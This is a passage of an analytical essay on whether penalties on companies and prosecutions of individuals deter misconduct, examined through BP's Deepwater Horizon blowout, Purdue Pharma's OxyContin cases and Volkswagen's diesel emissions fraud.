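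A survey called a cement bond log would have revealed this. A team was already on the rig with the equipment, and BP's best practices called for the survey. But BP had drawn up a decision tree for this well that required one only if fluid was lost during the cementing, and none was. At a meeting on the morning of 20 April, Guide asked whether to run the survey anyway. None of the BP, Halliburton and Transocean employees present said yes, and BP sent the team home.

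Barbier inferred that BP skipped the survey mainly to save time and money, which seems plausible for a well so far over budget. But the people at the meeting do not seem to have knowingly risked a disaster. Under their rule the survey was unnecessary, and nobody had a strong enough reason to object.

Skipping the survey was also a bad financial decision for BP. The survey would have cost about $1 million, including rig time. According to the National Commission, BP paid out tens of billions of dollars after the blowout. Assuming a loss of only $20 billion, the survey was worth running if it reduced the chance of such a disaster by more than 1 in 20,000. BP therefore had a strong financial reason to run it, regardless of what it had paid for Texas City.

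### The pressure test

The last safeguard was the *negative pressure test*. The crew replaces some of the mud with lighter seawater, releases any pressure and waits. If the cement has sealed the well, the pressure stays at zero, and a rise means something is leaking in.

Soon after 6 p.m. on 20 April, the pressure in the drill pipe began to rise. It reached 1,400 pounds per square inch and stayed there until the test ended. Vidrine had told the crew to conduct the test on a different pipe, the kill line, which showed no pressure and no flow, probably because the leftover sealing material had blocked it. Kaluza and Vidrine accepted the reading from the kill line. They and Transocean's crew attributed the pressure in the drill pipe to a "bladder effect". When Kaluza later explained this theory in an email, Patrick O'Bryan, BP's vice president for drilling in the Gulf, replied with more than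 500 question marks. No witness at the trial had heard of a bladder effect as a reason to pass a test.

Mark Hafle, BP's senior drilling engineer in Houston, did notice the problem. Vidrine phoned him at 8:52 that evening, about an hour after the test, and mentioned the two readings. According to BP's notes of a later interview with Hafle, he replied that a properly arranged test could not show pressure in one pipe and none in the other. He suggested possible faults, but Vidrine said he was satisfied, and Hafle did not pursue it. Hafle could have checked the data from the well on his office computer. When the call ended at 9:02, BP could still have prevented the disaster by closing the well within about 36 minutes. Twelve minutes later, Vidrine ordered the crew to continue removing the mud.

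Barbier found both men reckless. Neither had much to gain from not repeating the test, since repeating it would have been a very small burden compared with the danger. Vidrine had far more to lose than a bonus, because he was on the rig. O'Bryan was also aboard, on a visit, when it exploded. A larger fine on BP could hardly have added to the personal risk Vidrine and O'Bryan already faced. It is hard to explain Vidrine's decision unless he believed the well was safe.

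### Why the fines didn't reach these decisions

Money influenced some of the earlier choices. Judge Barbier described the decisions to drill the last 100 feet, skip the cement survey and use leftover sealing material as profit-driven. The National Commission was more cautious about motive. In a passage quoted in Legal Planet's *Plenty of Blame to Go Around* (2011), it wrote that many of the risky decisions saved the companies significant time and money, "whether purposeful or not". It traced most of the mistakes to poor management, which had not ensured that people fully considered the risks of saving time or money.

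BP's performance contracts help explain why earlier fines did not prevent the blowout. The Chemical Safety Board reviewed the contracts of employees at several levels who were connected with the well. These covered injury rates and compliance with rules but set no goals for continually improving process safety. A former vice president for drilling described "incredible pressure" to reduce costs in 2008 and 2009, while his production targets rose significantly. He cut costs by hundreds of millions of dollars. The vice president at the time of the blowout had several goals for containing costs and none for process safety. Specific cost-reduction targets helped cut the 2009 operating budget by about 10%.

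All this happened after the Baker Panel told BP, in January 2007, that it was measuring the wrong kind of safety. The penalties for Texas City cost BP's shareholders money, but these managers were making similar decisions elsewhere in the company, and the penalties did not change what they had to achieve to be judged successful.

The contracts don't prove that anyone skipped a precaution to earn a bonus. The former vice president told investigators that he had tried to stop managers from pressuring well site leaders over cost or time. He also said discussing safety and performance in the same conversation was still fairly new to them.

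BP learned from Texas City and developed a much stronger company-wide system for managing risk. The Chemical Safety Board criticized BP for applying that system too late and too incompletely at Macondo. BP did not carry out its process for assessing major accident risks there, and it dropped a 2008 plan to agree with its drilling contractors on who was responsible for each safeguard.

Barbier took a more favourable view of the system. He found that BP's process safety system in April 2010 covered both the well and the rig, and that nobody had shown it to be defective or a cause of the blowout. He and the Board disagreed partly because he had to decide whether the system's faults were a legal cause of this accident, while the Board was looking for weaknesses that make accidents more likely. His finding still weakens any claim that a better system would have saved the rig. BP's own standards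 already called for the cement survey, and people in the industry already knew how to read the pressure test.

The crew who carried out the pressure test worked for Transocean, a contractor. They had the authority to stop work, but BP's fine for a refinery explosion gave them no new reason to use it. Transocean required each worker to submit a daily card reporting safe or unsafe behaviour. Some hesitated to report problems because they had seen colleagues lose their jobs over a card. Many of the cards reported visible lapses such as missing safety glasses, and they contained little information about whether the well was sealed.

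The model in which a company deliberately preserves profitable misconduct fits Macondo badly. BP lost far more than it saved, and no evidence at the trial showed directors weighing a blowout against the likely fine. The failure looks more like the result of company-wide cost targets and warnings that reached almost no one. Bigger fines for Texas City might have made the board examine its drilling operations more closely. They would have done less to change the decisions of Vidrine and Hafle, who had the crucial information and misjudged it.

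### Who paid for the blowout

In November 2012, BP's exploration subsidiary agreed to plead guilty to crimes including manslaughter. It admitted that its well site leaders had supervised the pressure test negligently and had failed to alert engineers on shore to signs of trouble.

That account places the fault with people on the rig. Two years later, Barbier found that people in Houston were also at fault. The two accounts are technically compatible, because Vidrine phoned Hafle only after accepting the test. But BP's published investigation report left out the call and stated that there was no evidence that the well site leaders had consulted anyone outside their team about the abnormal pressure. Barbier called that statement "patently false" and inferred that the investigators had omitted the call to avoid further blame for BP.

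The Deepwater Horizon case gives mixed support to Coffee's argument that a company facing punishment will help identify the people responsible. BP's investigators interviewed Hafle, and their notes became the main evidence about the call. But the company also had a reason to keep head office out of its public account as much as it could.

Judge Barbier divided the fault between BP (67%), Transocean (30%) and Halliburton (3%). His finding that BP was grossly negligent raised the maximum civil penalty for the spill from $1,100 to $4,300 a barrel. BP later asked for changes to the findings or a new trial, but the court refused (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2015).

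BP argued that it should not face the higher penalty for its employees' misconduct unless the company had authorised or approved the misconduct, but Barbier disagreed. Before 1990, the government had to show that a sufficiently senior manager or supervisor knew of the misconduct, but Congress removed that requirement when it strengthened the law on oil spills.

Judge Barbier thought that the conduct of BP's employees deserved punitive damages, but the regional appeals court allowed them only if the recklessness came from company policy or involved an official who made policy. Vidrine and Hafle were too junior to count as such officials. Barbier was uncomfortable with this rule, remarking that oil and gas under pressure behave the same way whether an executive or a junior employee misreads the test. Such a rule could reward a company for leaving its most dangerous decisions to junior employees.

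Prosecutors charged only four BP employees, none of them from the onshore chain of command for the well. They charged Kaluza and Vidrine with manslaughter, and the other two over their conduct after the blowout. The charges against David Rainey, an executive, concerned estimates of the size of the leak, and those against Kurt Mix, an engineer, concerned deleted messages.

None of the four went to prison. The courts threw out the main manslaughter charges because the maritime law they relied on covered people who operate a ship, not those who supervise a well. Prosecutors then dropped the remaining manslaughter charges. Vidrine pleaded guilty to a pollution misdemeanour and received probation, while a jury acquitted Kaluza of the same offence. Another jury acquitted Rainey. Mix was convicted of obstruction, won a new trial and eventually pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

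The only people charged over the blowout itself were thus the two men who had been on the rig. Prosecutors did not charge Guide, who had approved the cementing and sent the survey team home, or Hafle, whom Barbier later found reckless in the civil case. Nor did they charge anyone for setting cost targets without corresponding goals for process safety, and it is not obvious what crime that would have been.

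## Why did Purdue Pharma offend again after its executives were convicted?

In May 2007, three years before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, Purdue Pharma's president, its chief lawyer and its former head of medical affairs pleaded guilty to crimes connected with the marketing of OxyContin, a slow-release tablet of the opioid oxycodone. All three were far more senior than BP's well site leaders, but their convictions were not enough to change the company's conduct. Purdue later admitted to a criminal conspiracy that began in the same month as the guilty pleas and lasted until at least March 2017.

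### The 2007 convictions

In 1995 Purdue held focus groups with doctors, many of whom were reluctant to prescribe OxyContin because of the risk of addiction. They wanted a long-lasting painkiller that was less addictive and harder to abuse. Purdue had no medical research showing that OxyContin was less addictive or harder to abuse, but marketed it that way from 1996, according to the *Statement of John L. Brownlee* (2007), which the federal prosecutor in charge of the case gave to a Senate committee. Prescriptions rose from about 300,000 in 1996 to nearly 6 million in 2001.

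Purdue's sales representatives told some doctors that it was hard to extract the oxycodone from a tablet for injection, although the company's own study had recovered about 68% of the drug by crushing a tablet, stirring it into water and drawing the liquid through cotton. In March 2001 employees decided not to write up evidence that patients in a trial had suffered withdrawal symptoms, because they feared it might "add to the current negative press", according to *The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc. and Top Executives Plead Guilty* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Virginia, 2007).

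The Purdue Frederick Company, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to the felony of misbranding OxyContin with intent to defraud or mislead. Purdue Pharma kept selling the drug under a five-year agreement with the Department of Health and Human Services that required independent reviews of its compliance.

The company agreed to pay $600 million. According to Judge James Jones in *United States of America v. The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc., et al*, the largest parts were a $276.1 million forfeiture, $160 million for government health programmes and at least $130 million for private claims. The criminal fine was only $500,000, the legal maximum.

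Brownlee told the Senate that the total penalty equalled 90% of Purdue's profit on OxyContin during the offence. Under Coffee's formula, a penalty smaller than the gain fails to deter even if the offender is certain to be caught. Although Purdue kept some profit on the drug, the penalty may still have exceeded the gain from the fraud, since doctors would presumably have prescribed some OxyContin without the false claims.

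The three executives pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour under the *responsible corporate officer doctrine*. This rule of American food and drug law lets a court convict executives who had the authority to prevent a violation and failed to, even if they didn't know about it. In *United States v. Park* (1975), a case about dirty warehouses at a retail chain, the Supreme Court said the law requires executives to exercise "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance". An executive escapes liability only if preventing the violation was objectively impossible.

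The doctrine avoids Buell's objection that senior managers seldom know enough to be guilty of an ordinary crime, but it also makes severe punishment hard to justify. The executives faced at most a year in prison, and sentencing guidelines recommended zero to six months. Jones thought whether to imprison them was a close call, but he accepted a deal with no prison time because the government had not proved that any of the three knew about the wrongdoing.

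Paul Goldenheim, the former medical chief, argued that even probation was too harsh. According to the *Defense Memorandum Concerning Sentencing of Dr. Paul Goldenheim*, nothing in the agreed facts suggested he had even been negligent, whereas the executive in *Park* had known of an official warning and failed to make sure his staff acted on it. His lawyers added that nobody could reliably measure whether the doctrine makes companies more careful. But Brownlee predicted that the convictions would be "a strong warning" to executives at other drug companies.

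### What the executives lost

Michael Friedman, the president, agreed to pay $19 million. Howard Udell, the chief lawyer, agreed to pay $8 million, and Goldenheim $7.5 million. Each also paid a $5,000 fine and received three years' probation and 400 hours of community service.

The Department of Health and Human Services then barred the executives from federal health programmes, which probably made it very hard for them to work in the drug industry. The ban was initially 20 years, according to Midpage's *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2010). The HHS Office of Inspector General announced that an administrative judge upheld a 15-year ban in January 2009. By 2012 it was 12 years. *D.C. Circuit Decides Case Involving Exclusion of Former Purdue Executives* (Fleder, 2012) reports that a federal appeals court found the ban lawful in principle but its length arbitrary.

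These penalties were much heavier than anything the BP employees received, but Purdue may have softened them by paying the executives. In an amended complaint against the company, its directors and several executives, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office cited board minutes from 2008 and 2009. According to the complaint, in February 2008 the directors voted to pay Friedman $3 million. That November they voted to pay Udell $5 million, and a year later they voted to pay him up to $1 million more.

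Massachusetts alleged that the directors made the payments to keep Friedman and Udell loyal. If the payments were a reward for pleading guilty, they offset about 16% of what Friedman had paid and up to 75% of what Udell had. They could also have been ordinary payments, such as a pension or severance. It is unclear whether Purdue or its owners reimbursed any of the $34.5 million directly. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Purdue Feels the Pain of OxyContin Felony, Fine* (2007) reported that the executives were paying with their own money.

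### Who made the decisions after 2007

Members of the Sackler family owned Purdue and always held a majority of the seats on its board. The Massachusetts complaint gives the most detailed account of how they used that power. It quotes many internal emails and board papers, but it presents one side of a lawsuit. Purdue replied that the complaint "distorts critical facts" and described the documents unfairly, according to Insurance Journal's *Family Behind Purdue Pharma Pushed Opioid Marketing, Massachusetts Says* (2019). The directors asked the court to dismiss the claims against them, and the case ended in a settlement.

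According to the complaint, the board voted in October 2006 that the three executives, but no member of the family, should plead guilty. A board can't choose whom prosecutors charge, so the directors may just have approved a deal the lawyers had already negotiated. Still, Richard Sackler had been chief executive for part of the offence period, and three of his relatives had been vice presidents. The responsible corporate officer doctrine could probably have applied to them too. It is hard to judge why prosecutors didn't use it against them, because Brownlee said secrecy rules prevented him from discussing much of the evidence.

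In February 2008, nine months after the guilty pleas, the board ordered Purdue to hire 100 more sales representatives. The same month, Richard Sackler told managers to measure sales in a way that gave more weight to higher-strength tablets. He asked for so much data and issued so many instructions that in 2012 Russell Gasdia, the vice president for sales and marketing, asked the chief executive to reduce Sackler's "direct contact" with the organisation.

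The board also received figures on *diversion*, the movement of prescription drugs into illegal use. Between October 2007 and June 2008, Purdue received 2,432 reports of concern about abuse or diversion of its opioids and carried out 63 field inquiries in response. The directors could therefore see that the company was looking into fewer than 3% of the reports in the field. Some reports may have been trivial or repeated, so the figures alone don't show that Purdue ignored real offences.

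In May 2009 staff told the board that Purdue had broken its agreement with the government. Managers were supposed to spend at least five days a year accompanying each sales representative, but headquarters had not set up a system to check this. Purdue dismissed three field employees, while the executives responsible kept their jobs. If the complaint is right, Purdue disciplined people too junior to have caused the problem.

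Purdue's pay structure encouraged its sales representatives to seek more prescriptions. The company's 2009 budget assumed an average salary of $89,708 and an average bonus of $43,470 per representative. Representatives who sold too little risked dismissal.

Purdue's own admissions are stronger evidence than the complaint. When it pleaded guilty again in November 2020, it admitted telling the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) that it had an effective programme against diversion. In fact it was marketing opioids to more than 100 doctors and other providers whom it had good reason to suspect of diverting them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Pleads Guilty to Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*. It also admitted giving the DEA misleading prescription data to raise the amount it was allowed to manufacture, paying two doctors to prescribe more of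 its drugs, and paying an electronic records company to promote them.

Purdue's plea did not name the people who made these decisions. In a separate civil case, the government alleged that five members of the Sackler family knew by 2012 that the legitimate market for Purdue's opioids had shrunk, and asked executives to win back the lost sales. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Global Resolution of Criminal and Civil Investigations*, the family members then approved a programme called "Evolve to Excellence", which directed more sales visits to doctors who were already prescribing extreme quantities. The family members settled, and no court determined whether they were liable.

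The 2020 offences differed from those of 2007, so the first case may have had some effect on what sales representatives told doctors, though Massachusetts alleged that it had little. In 2007, Purdue was still distributing material that described signs of addiction as "pseudoaddiction" and advised doctors to respond with more opioids.

### What the owners gained

The penalty on Purdue reached its decision-makers more directly than most corporate penalties do. A fine on BP took money from millions of shareholders, nearly all of whom had no say in how it drilled. The people in charge of Purdue owned the company, so the $600 million penalty came mostly out of their wealth.

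One good year's profit would cover everything Purdue had agreed to pay. In July 2007, staff told the board to expect a profit of more than $600 million that year, up from an earlier forecast of $407 million.

The owners could also take the profit out of Purdue before anyone else claimed it. In April 2008 Richard Sackler told relatives in a memo that the business was a "dangerous concentration of risk", according to the Massachusetts complaint. He suggested selling Purdue or else distributing more of its cash to the family. Between June 2008 and September 2009, the board voted for six distributions to the family totalling about $1.3 billion, more than twice the 2007 penalty.

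The Sackler family received about $10.7 billion from Purdue between 2008 and 2018, according to *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (Mulvihill, 2026). Family members say that nearly half of this went to taxes for the business. The rest was still more than eight times what Purdue and its three executives paid in 2007. Much of it may have come from lawful sales, since OxyContin was an approved drug with many legitimate patients. But a company can't pay a fine with profits it has already distributed, and the government alleged that the family had Purdue transfer assets to their trusts and holding companies partly to keep those assets from future creditors.

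### Why the convictions changed so little

The 2007 case punished three senior people, but the owners they worked for could replace them. Goldenheim had left Purdue in 2004, and Friedman left around the time of the pleas. Udell was still the company's chief lawyer in August 2007. Removing or frightening these men could not change the company's strategy if the board wanted to keep it.

The executives' convictions might have made their successors more cautious, but a new chief executive who refused to pursue higher sales risked dismissal by the same board. Even Purdue's chief executive may have faced the same pressure as the middle manager Coffee describes.

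If Massachusetts described it fairly, a 2008 memo by Richard Sackler suggests that the investigation taught the owners to protect themselves from the consequences of another case, which was not what prosecutors intended. Sackler warned that executives who change their loyalties under stress "can become a liability from the owners' viewpoint", and recommended John Stewart as chief executive for his loyalty. The board appointed Stewart two months later.

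The case is weak evidence against punishing individuals in general. Prosecutors convicted executives who had not controlled the board or received most of the profit, and they used an offence that didn't require proof of knowledge and so led to light sentences. The case doesn't show what would have happened if a member of the Sackler family had pleaded guilty, or if one of the executives had gone to prison.

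### The $5.5 billion penalty

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, facing about 3,000 lawsuits. Its 2020 plea agreement included a criminal fine of $3.544 billion and a criminal forfeiture of $2 billion. Judge Madeline Cox Arleo imposed both penalties when she sentenced the company on 28 April 2026, but the Justice Department had agreed to collect only $225 million, about 4% of the total.

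Purdue didn't have $5.5 billion, which is why Katersky, Barr and Mallin (2020), in *DOJ makes $8B settlement with Purdue Pharma*, called the amount largely symbolic. In bankruptcy, creditors share whatever the company still has, so each dollar for the Justice Department would have meant a dollar less for states, local governments and victims. The department therefore agreed to take $225 million of the $2 billion forfeiture in cash and to credit Purdue with up to $1.775 billion for value that went to state and local governments. It also agreed not to collect the fine, provided Purdue used its remaining assets to repay other creditors.

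The large settlement that took effect on 1 May 2026 is separate, and the family is paying most of it. The table shows how much each party is paying, and two of the sums are the same.

| Payment | Who pays | Amount | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal forfeiture | Purdue | $225 million | Justice Department |
| Federal civil settlement of 2020 | Sackler family | $225 million | Federal government |
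| Bankruptcy settlement | Purdue | About $900 million | States, local governments, victims and other creditors |
| Bankruptcy settlement | Sackler family | At least $6.5 billion over 15 years | States, local governments, victims and other creditors |

### The family's contribution

The Sacklers first agreed to pay much less. Under a plan that a bankruptcy judge approved in 2021, they would have contributed $4.325 billion over nine years, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. In return, the plan would have protected them from lawsuits over opioids, even those brought by people who hadn't agreed to it. The judge, Robert Drain, had no sympathy for the family but thought it would be hard to collect money from them by suing, Fortune (2021) reported.

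In June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* against protecting the Sackler family from future lawsuits under the plan, which was by then worth $6 billion. BioSpace's *Purdue Pharma, Sacklers Settle Opioid Lawsuits For $7.4B* says the problem was that the Sacklers would have received this protection without declaring bankruptcy themselves.

After the ruling, the states negotiated a larger payment from the family. Creditors who accept a smaller payout can now keep their right to sue the Sacklers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Purdue Pharma's $5.5 Billion Criminal Plea Deal Approved by Judge* (2026). The family's payment had already risen before the ruling, so it is hard to say how much the ruling added. But losing guaranteed protection from lawsuits can't have strengthened the family's bargaining position.

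The Sackler family paid more than $1.5 billion on 1 May 2026 and will pay about $1.4 billion more by May 2029 (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family Opioid*, 2026). If the family pays the remainder in equal yearly instalments and money earns 5% a year, its $6.5 billion is worth about $5.1 billion today. At the same rate, money withdrawn in 2013 would have grown by nearly 90% by 2026. On these rough assumptions, the settlement takes about half of what the family's withdrawals, after taxes on the business, would now be worth.

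That is a serious loss for the family, far more than the 2007 case cost them, but it still leaves them with a fortune from the years when Purdue was committing crimes. The loss came 18 years after the first of those withdrawals, so probably no one on the board in 2008 expected it.

Lawyers told Arleo that the Sacklers needed 15 years to pay because they had to sell other businesses to raise the cash. She was unconvinced and said they would "rather pay it from future money than pay now".

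### The case for settling and the victims' objections

Attorneys general from 55 states and territories supported the settlement. It pays for addiction treatment and prevention, bars the Sacklers from selling opioids in the United States and will make more than 30 million documents public. A new company, Knoa Pharma, has taken over Purdue's manufacturing. It has an independent monitor and a board with no connection to Purdue. No fine had ended the sales campaign that caused much of the harm, but the settlement does, because Knoa may not market opioids.

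Continuing the litigation would have been expensive and risky. The parties had already spent more than $1 billion on lawyers and other professionals. Some plaintiffs might have won large awards, but others might have received nothing. Jones had noted in 2007 that courts had repeatedly rejected claims by people harmed by OxyContin because they couldn't prove that Purdue's false statements had caused their injuries.

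Many victims nevertheless asked Arleo to reject the plea. Individual payments will probably range from about $8,000 to $16,000, and some families may get nothing because they can't find old prescriptions. Alexis Pluis, whose son died in 2014, would have needed medical records from 23 years ago. Arleo told Purdue's lawyers to find other ways for people to prove their claims.

The victims' other main objection was that nobody would go to prison. Ed Bisch, whose son died of an overdose in 2001, said that punishment by a fine means "legal for a price", according to Insurance Journal's *Purdue Pharma Receives $5.5B Sentence, Paving Way for Opioid Settlement* (2026). Arleo replied that she couldn't jail people the Justice Department hadn't charged. She said she had sent drug dealers to prison for selling OxyContin.

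The plea agreement reserved the government's right to prosecute Purdue's owners, officers and employees, and officials said in 2020 that they were still investigating individuals, according to WHYY's *Purdue Pharma reaches $8B opioid deal with Justice Department over Oxycontin sales*. The writer Patrick Keefe, quoted in Truthdig's *The 'Criminal Sentencing' of Purdue Was a Cruel Fiction*, reported that some Justice Department lawyers had objected in confidential memos to how gently the department was treating the Sacklers. By the time Arleo sentenced the company, more than five years after its plea, prosecutors had charged no owner or executive over the conduct it had admitted.

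## Did the prosecutions at Volkswagen reach the people who chose to cheat?

Prosecutors charged far more people at Volkswagen than at BP or Purdue. In the German city of Braunschweig alone, the fraud cases have involved 36 defendants, including the former chief executive Martin Winterkorn, according to heise online's *Emissions fraud*. Volkswagen's offence was also deliberate. People had to design and approve the cheating software, whereas a well site leader at BP could misread a pressure test by mistake.

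The software was a *defeat device*. It detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and changed how the engine ran, so that the car met the legal limits during the test but far exceeded them on the road (Giordano and Dahl, 2025, *German court sends VW execs to prison over Dieselgate scandal*).

The pollutants were nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog. Engineers can reduce them by feeding some of the exhaust back into the engine or by trapping them in a catalyst, but both methods use extra fuel or add wear to other parts. Regulators tested new models on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software compared the car's movements with that pattern. It ran the emissions controls in full when the two matched and turned the controls down otherwise.

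### The choice in 2006

Volkswagen wanted to sell many more diesel cars in the United States, where the new limit on nitrogen oxides was about a sixth of what European rules then allowed. When the company pleaded guilty in 2017, it signed a statement of facts describing what happened next. In 2006, supervisors in engine development realised they could not design a diesel that would both meet the limit and attract enough American customers. Engineers borrowed the idea for the software from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. Some employees objected, but at a meeting in about November 2006 a supervisor decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

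Volkswagen employees had another chance to stop the cheating in 2012, when parts in some American cars were failing. Engineers suspected that the software was leaving cars in test mode on the road, which put extra strain on the exhaust system. They explained this to their supervisors, who told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate it. Engineers then made the software better at recognising a test by having it check whether anyone was turning the steering wheel.

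The statement of facts identifies the supervisors only by letters, and the people on trial in Braunschweig disagreed about who was responsible. Engineers said the manipulation had been imposed "from above" despite their objections, heise online reported. Managers said they had only asked for the problems to be solved and had never insisted on an illegal solution. Both accounts could be partly true. A manager who demands a cheap, clean engine on time, and doesn't ask how the engineers achieved it, can cause a fraud without ordering it. Coffee describes a similar situation, in which headquarters sets a target and leaves the division to meet it. But this explanation can't apply to the supervisor at the 2006 meeting, who knew what the software did.

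That supervisor also knew that getting caught would be bad. Before anyone wrote the software, American law already allowed a civil penalty of more than $30,000 for each car that a manufacturer sold without a valid approval. For the roughly 480,000 two-litre diesels with the device that Volkswagen later sold in the United States, the penalty could have come to more than $14 billion.

The chance of detection probably mattered more. If the device was worth €1 billion to Volkswagen, an invented figure, then by Coffee's formula the €33 billion that the scandal eventually cost should have deterred the company if it thought the chance of paying it was above about 3%. A lower estimate would have been plausible in 2006, because regulators relied on a laboratory test that the software was built to pass. The supervisors may never have made such an estimate. They also had their own positions to consider,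 and admitting that the American diesel had failed would have hurt them at once, while a fine on Volkswagen might come years later or never.

### The cover-up

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements they had taken with portable equipment while driving diesel cars on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. California's air regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency began investigating the cause.

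Oliver Schmidt, who ran Volkswagen's environmental and engineering office in Michigan, wrote to a colleague that they first had to decide whether to be honest. Employees instead blamed technical faults. Volkswagen recalled nearly 500,000 cars for a software update, but California tested the updated cars and found the same problem. The regulators then withheld approval of the 2016 models. Volkswagen admitted to using the device in September 2015, after one employee told California about it against instructions. When word spread that the company's lawyers were about to order staff to preserve documents, about 40 employees at Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of them.

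Heavy penalties can discourage people from starting a fraud but also give them a reason to continue one they have already started. By 2014, Volkswagen had sold hundreds of thousands of illegal cars, so its incentives were quite different from those in 2006. Confessing meant an almost certain penalty of billions of dollars, while lying offered some chance of escape. A larger maximum fine would have made lying more attractive, unless confessing earned a large enough discount. The prospect of prison affects individuals in the same way.

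### What Volkswagen paid

Estimates of the total cost range from "more than €30 billion" to heise online's €33 billion. The table shows the largest penalties and the main American settlement.

| Payment | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| US settlement over two-litre cars, for buybacks, compensation and environmental projects | 2016 | Up to $14.7 billion |
| US criminal fine | 2017 | $2.8 billion |
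| US civil penalties | 2017 | $1.5 billion |
| Braunschweig prosecutor's sanction on Volkswagen | 2018 | €1 billion |
| Munich prosecutor's sanction on Audi | 2018 | €800 million |
| Stuttgart prosecutor's sanction on Porsche | 2019 | €535 million |

The fines, civil penalties and German sanctions total a little over €6 billion, about a fifth of the total cost. Most of the rest went on buying back and repairing cars, compensating owners and investors, and fighting lawsuits. The cost could still rise. In February 2025 French prosecutors called for Volkswagen to face charges of aggravated fraud, according to Fortune's *4 former Volkswagen managers convicted in ‘dieselgate’ emissions-cheating scandal* (2025).

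The fraud cost Volkswagen far more than it could plausibly have earned, so the company would have done better to give up on selling diesels in the United States. But shareholders bore most of the loss, so it doesn't show that the people who decided to cheat ended up worse off.

### Who was punished

The table lists the main criminal cases against individuals, from the highest rank down. The German press does not give the full names of some defendants.

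| Person | Position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Winterkorn | Chief executive of Volkswagen | Charged in both countries, denies wrongdoing; German trial halted over ill health |
| Rupert Stadler | Chief executive of Audi | Suspended sentence and a fine, 2023 |
| Heinz-Jakob Neusser | Head of development for the Volkswagen brand | 1 year 3 months, suspended, 2025 |
| Jens H. | Head of diesel engine development | 4 years 6 months in prison, 2025 |
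| Hanno J. | Head of drive electronics | 2 years 7 months in prison, 2025 |
| Unnamed | Department head | 1 year 10 months, suspended, 2025 |
| Oliver Schmidt | Head of the environmental office in Michigan | 7 years in prison and a $400,000 fine, 2017 |
| James Liang | Engineer | 3 years 4 months in prison and a $200,000 fine, 2017 |

The American courts were much faster. Liang, who had helped to develop the device and later cooperated with prosecutors, was sentenced less than two years after the fraud became public, and Schmidt a few months later. But the United States could imprison only people it could arrest. The FBI arrested Schmidt at Miami airport at the end of a holiday. Winterkorn, Neusser and others the United States had charged stayed in Germany, which does not normally extradite its own citizens to countries outside the European Union.

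As a result, the longest sentence so far went to Schmidt, whose main offence was lying to regulators in 2015. He made a harmful choice, and an honest answer might have ended the fraud sooner, but he was not one of the people who approved the device in 2006.

The Braunschweig court came closer to the people who chose to cheat. In May 2025, it gave its heaviest sentence to Jens H., the former head of diesel engine development. *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (Connor, 2025) reports that prosecutors had asked for terms of two to four years and thought only one of the four defendants should avoid prison. The court gave Jens H. more than four years and suspended two of the other sentences. One of those was for Neusser, the most senior of the four, who took charge of the brand's development only in 2013. His lighter sentence may be reasonable despite his rank if sentences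 should reflect responsibility for the original choice.

Stadler is the most senior person convicted so far. He admitted fraud by negligence, so his conviction too was for failing to stop the fraud rather than for deciding to start it.

None of the four Braunschweig defendants has a final sentence. The verdict was still under appeal in late November 2026, more than 18 years after the first rigged cars went on sale, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Abgasaffäre*. On 24 November the same court opened the last of its large trials, against six former managers and employees. Prosecutors accuse them of knowing about the device and failing to stop the company from making and selling more than nine million of the cars. The court is running four of these trials at the same time. It has scheduled over 150 hearings for this one, the last in December 2028, so any convictions would come some 22 years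 after the meeting at which a supervisor said not to get caught.

This delay makes the case a weaker test of whether punishing individuals deters misconduct. Probably no one in 2006 pictured a prison sentence in 2025, and many of the people involved have since retired. The delay also makes it harder for courts to establish who said what. But people at other carmakers had a warning well before 2025, when they saw someone in their industry go to an American prison in 2017. Wider evidence is needed to judge whether such swift punishment deters better than severe punishment that comes late.

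### Winterkorn's case

Winterkorn, once Germany's highest-paid executive, resigned days after the scandal broke. According to Fortune (2024), he is charged with fraud and market manipulation, faces up to ten years in prison if convicted, and denies the allegations.

The case against Winterkorn, Volkswagen's former CEO, has stopped and started for years. DW's *Market manipulation charges dropped against ex-VW CEO* (2021) reported that the Braunschweig court dropped the market-manipulation charge in January 2021, when it expected to try him for fraud the following month. His health then kept him out of the trial of the four managers. The court revived the dropped charge in December 2023, according to DW's *VW's Dieselgate* (2023). His own trial began in September 2024, but an accident interrupted it within weeks. The Week's *German court suspends diesel scandal trial of former Volkswagen CEO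 Winterkorn* (2025) reported that the judges "provisionally terminated" it in July 2025 because Winterkorn, then 78, was not well enough. He may never face a verdict, although the judges called his condition a temporary impediment and said an expert would keep reviewing it.

Convicting Winterkorn would still largely fail to address the original decision to cheat. He became chief executive of Volkswagen in January 2007, a few weeks after the meeting described in the statement of facts. Prosecutors told the court that he knew about the illegal software by May 2014, Connor reports, which is earlier than he has acknowledged. If they are right, he was the most powerful decision-maker in the cover-up and had about 16 months in which he could have stopped the sales and told the regulators.

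### The money that protected executives

In 2019 prosecutors charged Herbert Diess, then Volkswagen's chief executive, and Hans Dieter Pötsch, who chaired its supervisory board, with telling investors about the scandal too late. The court closed the case in May 2020 in return for payments of €4.5 million for each man, and Volkswagen paid the whole €9 million.

The payment was about 0.03% of what the scandal cost Volkswagen. It resembles the case in the model of Admati and colleagues in which a company covers, at little cost to itself, a fine that would have hurt its manager. But neither man was convicted, so the money was not a fine for proven wrongdoing. Diess had also joined Volkswagen only in July 2015, too late to have had any part in choosing the device. Defending a new chief executive against a doubtful charge is one of the better uses of indemnification.

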